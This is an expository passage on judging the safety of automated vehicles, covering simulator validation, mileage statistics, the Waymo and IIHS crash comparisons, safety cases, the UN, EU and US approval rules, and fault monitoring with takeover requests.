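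If the real car stops up to 0.8 m further on than the simulated one, a simulated run that ends 2 m short of a pedestrian still counts as a pass, but one that ends 0.5 m short does not, because the real car might have hit the person. A good average match is not enough, since a simulator can be accurate on average and still consistently underestimate stopping distances on wet roads.

The comparison supports the simulator only near the conditions that the team tried. Dry runs at 30 and 50 km/h are good evidence for a dry run at 40 but poor evidence for a wet one at 70. Yet engineers most need simulation for events too rare or dangerous to stage. Sensors are especially hard to simulate, and Ghalan and colleagues found that their simulated fog was convincing but misleading. The GlobalAutoRegs entry for *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists simulation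 credibility and confirmatory testing among the subjects of the UN guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revised version came before the September 2026 session.

### The competent and careful driver

Engineers also need a numerical pass mark. The UN standard, a "competent and careful human driver" in the draft that Connected Automated Driving quotes, does not include one. An older text, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how regulators can express that standard as a number.

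Guidance in that regulation describes a model driver faced with a car cutting in. The driver notices the other car when it strays 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver reaches full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds after that.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 m before the model driver brakes, 2.9 m while the braking builds up and 0.7 m afterwards, so the driver avoids a crash if the gap was more than about 10 m at the start. An automated car that starts with a 15 m gap and still hits the other car has failed, but if the gap was 8 m, the crash counts as unpreventable under the model.

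The model produces clear, repeatable results but covers only part of careful driving. A careful person might have seen the other driver glancing over a shoulder and slowed down two seconds earlier. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a similar imaginary driver, who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". Neither model helps much with a cyclist's ambiguous wave or a double-parked lorry, where an assessor still has to judge what a careful driver would do.

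### How many miles would prove it

It may seem simpler to drive the car until the crash record settles the matter. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, set that chance to 0.05:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a maker's self-driving cars have travelled a million miles without a death, it can claim with 95% confidence only that their death rate is below three per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they match this rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to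 cover that distance.

That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take some 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare the injury rate with that of human drivers. They concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that a car was safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

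Someone has to approve a release on incomplete evidence. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the cars being slightly safer, which test mileage cannot establish before release.

### What the driverless fleets have shown since

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Nearly all of those miles came after release. In 2020, the year the company opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there. Human drivers in the area would have had an average of about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance, so the first passengers could not have judged the cars' safety from the crash record.

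The most useful outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. The data on human crashes came from police records, while the Waymo data came from reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator, which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report.

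To make Waymo's crash rate comparable with that of human drivers, three researchers read every crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including the doubtful ones. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

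The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. They started with 372 driverless Waymo incidents on public roads. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, since about half of human crashes go unreported. Still, injury crashes are a safer basis for comparison because they leave less room for choice about what to count.

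Waymo publishes its own comparison, using a method from a peer-reviewed paper by its researchers. The paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The intervals for Waymo below are calculated from the published counts and treat the human rate as exact.

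| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the streets the fleet uses, with injury crashes scaled up for under-reporting |
| Injury crashes per million miles | Fleet 0.28, humans 1.49 | Fleet 0.67, humans 3.77 |
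| Ratio for injury crashes | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) | 0.18 (about 0.15 to 0.21) |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 1; ratio 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) | 7 with injuries, 93 expected; ratio 0.08 (about 0.03 to 0.16) |
| Crashes with cyclists | 3; ratio 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) | 9 with injuries, 65 expected; ratio 0.14 (about 0.06 to 0.26) |
| Fatal crashes | None, about 1.1 expected | Not separated from serious injuries |

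The ratios for injury crashes almost match, although the underlying rates differ by a factor of more than two. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets where its taxis drive. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, a comparison that doesn't need the adjustment.

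A little of the difference arises because about half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But the airbag result doesn't depend on passengers, and empty cars cannot account for 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on ordinary streets in these cities.

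The evidence is much weaker for deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet no better than average would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives about six. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, a fleet equal to human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo accepts that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

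The company's figures for serious injuries and deaths together imply about three crashes where 58 would be expected, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment (9 against 13 expected) are still too few to show a difference, and the company has too few motorway miles to analyse.

These studies also use a lower standard than the UN rules. They compare the car with the average driver in a crash database, and that average includes drunk, speeding and distracted people. Beating it is good for public health, but it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a competent and careful person. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of competent and careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

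### When the software changes

All of these figures combine miles driven by many versions of the software, so they are open to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection that changing the code weakens the evidence from earlier miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list comment by the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that inference from mileage also assumes that the system's use stays the same. Moving to a new city changes how the system is used. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include no city with much snow, so they provide little evidence of how its cars would cope with a winter in Minneapolis.

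Waymo defends pooling miles from different software versions by arguing that smaller groups give weaker statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are true, but they justify pooling only for assessing the programme as a whole. Someone approving an update needs to know whether the new version is worse than the last one.

According to Waymo (2026), the fleet had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. The fleet would normally have more than 30 injury crashes over that distance, so if one version lasted three months, its record could reveal a large change in their number. But at the fleet's past rate, a version would have about 0.6 serious-injury crashes in three months, and one three times as dangerous would have fewer than two, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

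Miles driven with earlier versions still provide some evidence about an updated car, because they show that the maker's methods have produced good versions before, and most of the car may not have changed. How much weight they deserve is a judgement that depends on the update, and the release tests have to provide the rest of the evidence.

### How test results mislead

A maker can pass a fixed test without making the car much safer. In 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen diesels whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Engineers can also tune a car to a test without being dishonest. If they keep fixing whatever fails in the same 500 scenarios, the car will eventually pass all 500, and the score will no longer predict how it handles a new one. The obvious remedy is to test with scenarios the developers have never seen, but each scenario can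 serve that purpose only once.

When a safety driver prevents a crash, for example by braking before the car hits a cyclist, the automated system's failure does not appear in the crash record. Data from Teoh and colleagues may reflect this effect. Among possibly police-reportable crashes, the automated vehicle was the one that struck something in 1 of 41 cases with a driver in the vehicle, compared with 11 of 64 in Waymo's driverless operation. The companies, streets and dates also differed between the groups, and the researchers draw no conclusion about safety drivers from these numbers.

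When a test driver takes over from the car, developers simulate what would have happened otherwise to find out whether the car would have failed, so the answer depends on their simulator. In its first report to California, covering September 2014 to November 2015, Google listed 69 occasions when its test drivers had taken over for safety. Its simulations suggested that 13 would have ended in contact with something if the driver had not taken over.

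California required every company testing self-driving cars there to report disengagements, in which the driver took over from the system. The rule covered failures of the technology and cases where the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety, so one might report every time a nervous driver grabbed the wheel, while another might report only the cases that looked dangerous when simulated afterwards.

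In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu had six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one about every 13,200 miles. Nobody can tell from those numbers alone whether Baidu had better cars, easier streets or a narrower definition of a disengagement. Ranking companies this way also rewards safety drivers for waiting longer before they take over. The counts are more useful within one company, where engineers can keep the definition and routes constant and look for a change.

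### Tests by the maker and tests by others

The maker can run millions of simulations, inspect the software's internal state and test every version. But it also chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the pass mark, and loses money if the release is late. Outside testers have fewer conflicts of interest but can run far fewer tests. An authority with a week on a track might manage a hundred runs, and if it publishes the tests in advance, the maker can prepare the system for them.

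The UN rules leave most of the testing to the maker and have outsiders check the work. Under the March 2026 draft, authorities judge the maker's test environments and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal government does not approve a model before sale.

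Outside researchers also depend on the makers for data. The IIHS team chose its own method and drew its own conclusions, but its mileage figures came from Waymo. IIHS notes that companies need not report their mileage and that Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs. The team also found 41 possibly police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo deserves credit for publishing its mileage and the data behind its comparison, which lets critics redo the calculations. A company with a worse record would have good reason to keep its mileage private.

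An authority can get more from a small number of tests by choosing them at random from the maker's own simulated runs. If it picks 50 and the real car's behaviour on a track matches the simulation in all of them, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of runs that would disagree, among scenarios that can be staged on a track. Because the maker cannot predict which runs will be chosen, it can prepare only by making the whole simulator more accurate.

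## Making and judging the safety case

Fifty track runs that match the simulator show only that the simulator is accurate. Someone still has to judge whether the runs, proofs, reviews and road mileage together show that the car is safe enough to release. The maker explains why it thinks they do in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without the claims and arguments, a regulator has to guess what each test report was meant to prove.

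### A small safety case: stopping for a school bus

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus while children get on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and usually a stop sign on a folding arm. Suppose a maker of driverless taxis claims that, within its operational design domain (ODD), the car stops for a signalling school bus and waits until the signals end, failing in at most one in 100,000 encounters. The claim needs a failure rate because no machine stops every time, and without a rate nobody could say how many failures would refute it. The maker splits the claim into four smaller ones.

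| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Where an assessor should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car applies the right rule | Lawyers turned each state's law into a written requirement | List of state laws, with review dates | States differ on divided roads; who watches for changes in the law? |
| It recognises the signals in time | It sees the lights from further away than it needs to stop | Track runs in which the camera picked out the lights at 60 m | Timing; low sun; a van hiding the bus |
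| It stops and stays stopped | The planner treats the road as closed until the signals end | 600 simulated encounters without a failure | Are 600 enough, and how varied were they? |
| Neither a fault nor remote staff can send it past | If the car cannot read the signals, it waits | Fault injection; written procedures for remote staff | What happens if a remote worker wrongly tells the car that the lights are off? |

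The second claim fails because the car may need to detect the bus's lights from 66 m away, and its range is 60 m. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m to stop. To stop 6 m short of the bus, it must start responding 51 m away. The lights flash, though, and the software may need a full second to tell them from steady ones. The car covers another 15 m in that second, which brings the total to 66 m. The maker could slow the car down near buses, make it brake harder or improve the cameras, and each change would need new evidence.

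The 600 simulated encounters have a different weakness, which is their small number. By the 3/n rule, 600 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.5%. At that rate, a fleet that met 400 signalling buses every school day could illegally pass two of them a day. To support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000, the maker would need about 300,000 varied encounters without a failure. In practice, these would have to be simulated, so the claim would depend on how well the simulator reproduces a flashing lamp against low sun.

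Assessors should also look for missing claims, which is harder than criticising the stated ones. None of the four claims covers a bus whose lights come on when the car is already alongside, or a child who is still crossing after the lights go off.

### UL 4600 and the claims after release

UL 4600 is probably the best-known standard for safety cases for autonomous vehicles. UL, the testing company, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't set pass marks or prescribe particular tests. Much of it lists things that can go wrong, and the maker has to deal with each relevant item or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists help makers notice claims missing from their safety case, but only those the drafters thought of.

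UL 4600 also calls for makers to keep checking their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the maker has to treat the claim as doubtful and repair the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. Engineers cannot tell from a crash count alone which part of their reasoning was wrong.

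For the school-bus claim, the obvious indicator is the number of illegal passes per 100,000 encounters. If the claim is true, a fleet that meets 8,000 signalling buses a month should illegally pass about one in 12 months of school. The chance of two or more illegal passes in the first month would be about 0.3%, so two would be reason enough to stop believing the claim. The maker could get an earlier warning from a second indicator, the share of buses whose lights the car first detects at less than 66 m.

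Collecting the data can be harder than setting the threshold. A car that fails to recognise a school bus will not log that it passed one illegally. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymo's taxis and said some happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December. An assessor should therefore ask who counts the failures and whether anyone outside the company can count them.

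### Who checks the argument

The main criticism of safety cases is that the maker writes the argument and picks the evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and would learn more by trying to show that it isn't. This can happen without dishonesty. The engineer who chose the 600 simulated encounters may not have thought of a van parked in front of the bus.

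Defenders of safety cases reply that independent assessors can supply the missing scepticism, but assessors have a mixed record. In 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the case and left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years. The defence company QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser and failed to stop the flawed safety case.

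The Nimrod case is more an argument for better assessors than against safety cases, since without a safety case the hazards would have been just as dangerous and harder to trace. But it shows that appointing an outside assessor is not enough. The assessor must also read the evidence, have the right to raw data and further tests, and be able to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

The draft UN rules of January 2026 required independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case and a danger then emerges. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, listed these gaps in comments to the American regulator. The group wants makers to be free to use their own staff,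 with enough organisational separation, as ISO 26262 allows. Internal reviewers know the system better and can see trade secrets without difficulty, but their review seems a poor substitute for an outside one because they work for the maker.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raises a more awkward objection, that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. The group has an interest in lighter review, but the objection is plausible, because an authority would need people who can find errors like the missing second in the school-bus calculation. The group would prefer officials to audit the documents without holding up deployment. Those audits would need much the same expertise, and the taxis might already be on the road when they took place.

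The group also worries that plaintiffs in American courts, who can demand internal documents, could use safety analyses as admissions, and it wants protection against this. A maker that expects its safety analysis to be used against it at trial may well disclose fewer weaknesses. But the safety case is some of the best evidence of what the maker knew, so blanket protection would make makers considerably less accountable.

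### What the UN rules require

Both UN texts set four main duties: an audited safety management system, credible testing, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Sidley notes that the draft required periodic independent audits of the safety management system, internal and external. These audits are meant to check whether the company has working processes for finding risks, but they cannot show that a particular car is safe. A company with excellent procedures could still overlook the flashing lights.

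The testing provisions cover simulators in detail, down to the qualifications of the people who run them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this excessive and would judge the simulator by its outputs. That approach is sound when track results exist for comparison, but without them an assessor has to rely partly on the skill of the people who built the simulation.

In the safety case, the maker must argue that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and the authority assesses the argument. The January draft let each country choose whether to run confirmatory tests as well, and did not define the scenarios precisely. The industry group complained about the uncertainty, although some unpredictability is useful in such tests. After release, the maker must monitor the fleet, report certain events, keep recorded data, and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis.

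Few of the performance requirements contain numbers. Sidley quotes one provision from the draft, that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Another compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the collision provision is absolute, when blocked sensors and the physics of braking make some collisions unavoidable, and that nobody can yet measure the comparison with a human driver. The first objection depends partly on how the provision is read, since a car can be in a collision without causing it. The second is stronger. A proposed clarification logged under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each maker explain how it determines and applies the human-driver standard, with no approach presumed better than another. Two makers could then meet the same rule using different definitions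 of a competent and careful driver, and an authority would have to judge the definition as well as the car.

### When the UN rules take effect

The World Forum adopted two texts in June 2026 because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Late changes to the regulation were mostly editorial, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists changes to the fallback requirements and the recording specifications.

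Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty parties six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do, and otherwise takes effect on the day the period ends, at the end of January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the text, also expected it to take effect that month, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Objections from more than one-fifth of the parties look unlikely, given that the major car markets supported the rules.

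Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, and it does not bind carmakers by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each party should begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. In January, China's representative told the working party that China was preparing a national rule based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs lists a mandatory Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on 30 July 2026, that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

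Authorities may have to judge the first safety cases without agreed guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum will consider a guidance document in November and could adopt it in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect about two months before that. The rules are also still changing. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and more uniform audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fleet-wide plan makes sense because one faulty software update can affect every car at once.

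### Approval before sale in Europe

The European Union already requires approval before fully automated vehicles are sold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves. The manufacturer submits a description of the system, its safety concept, test results and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. National approval authorities, or testing bodies they appoint, assess this material before the authorities issue a certificate.

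The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is easier to measure than the skill of an imaginary careful driver, but it is probably a lower standard. A maker that used the same crash statistics for both EU and UN approval might need a further argument for the UN approval.

The EU also limits makers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under its small-series scheme. The European Commission had planned to set requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. Its amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, declares it appropriate to lift the limit first for automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, and sets the tests for it. Such a cap limits how many people a mistaken approval can hurt before someone notices, though it doesn't make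 any single car safer.

The parking tests show how much a maker can still influence an official examination. An obstacle appears in the car's path in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or just after the start of a ramp, and the car must stop. The maker specifies this obstacle, the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition means that a car unable to detect a crawling toddler would be tested with something larger. The authority can close this gap if someone there thinks of such a case, because it sets the pass mark and can demand more scenarios, and the car must avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

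Prior approval at least requires a maker to show its reasoning to an official before release. Britain also chose prior authorisation in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. But approval is reliable only if the examination is thorough. European authorities, for example, approved the Volkswagen diesels that cheated on emissions tests.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, a car that has a steering wheel and pedals and meets the ordinary federal standards needs no federal permission to drive itself. None of those standards covers how well the software drives. The maker of the taxi in the school-bus example could therefore put it on the road without showing NHTSA any of its four claims, although some states require a permit. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall once the cars start passing school buses.

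NHTSA reviews a vehicle beforehand mainly when the maker needs an exemption because the design breaks a standard, for example by having no brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of exemption. General exemptions allow commercial use on one of four grounds, such as overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle. Special exemptions cover research, demonstrations and a few other purposes. From 2016 to 2025 NHTSA issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and in April 2025 it opened them to vehicles built in the United States.

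Since June 2025 NHTSA has also used a more flexible approach to general exemptions. It can issue an operational authorisation with conditions that it revises as the system develops. A maker might begin by operating at low speed in one neighbourhood and later ask to cover a larger area. This comes close to the staged approval that a safety case needs, because each expansion adds situations that the old evidence did not cover.

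Exemptions lead NHTSA to review the wrong cars, because whether a vehicle needs one depends on its pedals and displays, which have little to do with recognising a school bus. NHTSA is also removing some of the reasons to apply. In March 2026 it proposed to drop the rules on windscreen wiping, defrosting and gear displays for automated vehicles without manual controls, and in June it proposed to adapt the braking standard. These changes are sensible, since there is no driver who needs to see through the windscreen. But makers that no longer need an exemption will not have to accept the conditions NHTSA attaches to it.

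On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for how automated vehicles drive, which it expects to lead to one or more federal standards. By law such a standard must be practicable and objective, with tests that manufacturers can use to check their own vehicles. NHTSA could, for example, require a car to stop at least 6 m from a signalling school bus in each of ten track runs. A car could pass all ten and still fail to detect a bus when the sun is low. In January 2025 NHTSA had acknowledged that the data and methods for standards on automated driving did not yet exist, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out in its comments.

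A safety case can cover conditions that ten track runs leave out, but it does not fit the legal form of a federal vehicle standard. The industry group suggests NHTSA could require one through an ordinary regulation on documents and record-keeping. The United States is much less likely to adopt the whole UN text. It voted for the GTR, but Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" will not write the GTR into its own regulations.

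The group says NHTSA lacks the authority to conduct reviews before sale, so they would probably require an act of Congress. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which Sidley describes as a bill to clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If Congress removed the states' permits without creating an NHTSA review to replace them, the car might be on the road before any official saw the school-bus argument.

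## Detecting malfunctions and warning people in time

The last claim in the school-bus safety case was that a car will wait if it cannot read the bus's signals. The car must therefore detect when it cannot read them. A blocked camera is easy to detect. A misreading, such as when the camera works but the software mistakes the flashing lights for a shop sign, is much harder to detect because nothing in the car registers a problem. Even when the car detects a problem, a warning helps only if it reaches someone who still has time to act.

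### How a car detects its own faults

The simplest checks cover single components. When the car starts, its computers test their memory, and its software checks that each sensor has power and sends a plausible signal. Other checks run throughout the drive, such as the watchdog, a separate timer that a computer must keep resetting. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a switch to a backup.

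*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which applies only on motorways and similar roads, requires continuous self-checks for both failures and poor performance. For example, after the car starts, its sensors must detect at least one object as far away as the manufacturer says they can. A camera with a dirty lens could fail that check even if its electronics were working perfectly.

A sensor can pass its own tests and still be wrong, so engineers compare its readings with those of other sensors. In the earlier example, the camera reported a 36 m gap as 41 m, and a radar reading of 36 m would have exposed the error. With two sensors, the software can detect only that they disagree, and the safe response is to use the shorter distance. A third sensor lets it follow the two that agree. The comparison needs a tolerance because healthy sensors never match exactly. A tolerance of 10 cm would cause constant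 alarms, and one of 10 m would miss the camera's 5 m error.

Engineers can also put a simple program in charge of a complex one. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a way to do this in the 1990s, called the simplex design. A complex controller normally drives, and a simpler one that engineers can verify stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the car leaves a defined set of safe states. The monitor could use the RSS following-distance formula, which gave 40.4 m at 20 m/s. If the learned planner let the gap shrink to nearly that distance, the simple controller would brake. The switch has to come slightly early because the gap can shrink between checks. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the car loses half a metre between checks.

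This design appeals to regulators because the proof needs to cover only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. The guarantee holds even if the learned planner behaves badly. But like the RSS proof, it depends on accurate sensing, and the monitor usually gets its distances from the same perception system as the planner.

A car can also leave its ODD with every part working. Maps and satellite positioning show when a motorway is about to end, but the effects of weather are harder to measure. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensing range and to compensate, for instance by slowing down. It sets a minimum forward range of 150 m for a top speed of 130 km/h, and 90 m for 100 km/h. If spray cuts the range to 90 m, the car should slow to 100 km/h. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s², so the car should slow further on a slippery road.

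### Errors that trigger no warning

All of these checks need a measurable sign of trouble, but a perception network can be wrong without producing one. Networks usually score each answer, and engineers can treat a low score as a warning. But an unfamiliar image can closely match the wrong pattern and get a high score, as a husky in the snow probably would have from the wolf classifier. A high-confidence mistake can also trigger the wrong safety response, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in October 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

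Some mistakes show up as inconsistencies in a system's output over time. Federal investigators found that Uber's software detected the woman in Tempe more than five seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. A monitor that compared successive labels could have treated the changes as a sign of trouble and slowed the car, even if the network had assigned each label high confidence.

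Regulation No. 157 has a single provision on such errors. A perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", and the maker must show how its design prevents one. Most of the regulation's other requirements use the stricter "shall". The softer wording is realistic, but it makes compliance depend heavily on the maker's argument. Evidence of confident errors therefore often comes from outside the car, as it did from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

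### Why most alarms are false

Suppose dangerous faults occur once in 10,000 hours of driving. A monitor catches 99% of them and gives one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours it gives 0.99 real alarms on average and 100 false ones, so the share that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

The monitor is very good at catching faults, but faults are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would get three false alarms a year and a real one about every 34 years. Most drivers would learn that the alarm means nothing. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A driver who did the same would ignore nearly all of the monitor's alarms.

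Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, for example by allowing a larger difference between sensor readings, but it will miss more faults. The table compares two settings for a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The figures for the stricter monitor are invented too.

| | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults caught | 99% | 90% |
| False alarms per car | One per 100 hours | One per 1,000 hours |
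| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 8% |
| False alarms across the fleet | 300 a day | 30 a day |
| Missed faults across the fleet | One every 33 days | One every 3.3 days |

The better setting depends on the costs. If p is the probability that a fault is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should give an alarm whenever the probability of a fault is above about 0.1%. Even a well-tuned monitor may therefore give mostly false alarms. The formula treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but that harm should include the chance that a false alarm makes someone ignore the next real one.

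Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by having the car act before it warns anyone. When the evidence is weak, the car can increase its distance from the vehicle ahead and wait for another sensor reading before sounding an alarm. Waiting also adds risk, since a car at 130 km/h travels 18 m in half a second.

### The ten-second takeover

At Level 3, some warnings require the fallback user to start driving. Regulation No. 157 specifies the sequence. The version described here has applied since January 2023, and amendments were on the World Forum's agenda in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

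For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, or for a failure that affects compliance with the regulation, the request must come as soon as the car detects the event or failure. The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this kind of stop.

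| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving, shows an instruction to take the wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off films on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and includes one the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop and turns on the hazard lights | 167 m | 361 m |
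| About 14 s or 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the system must be able to sense 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. A driver may take ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, so if the system detects a stationary lorry at that range, it has to brake by itself. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the request and to make emergency manoeuvres when a collision is imminent.

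The driver is also not guaranteed ten seconds' warning. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may begin its stop at once, and the United Nations text allows for the system no longer meeting the other requirements. The maker must declare in advance which failures lead to an immediate stop. The declaration would matter in court, because a driver who had two seconds' warning should not be judged as if they had ten. The car must also log each request and its cause.

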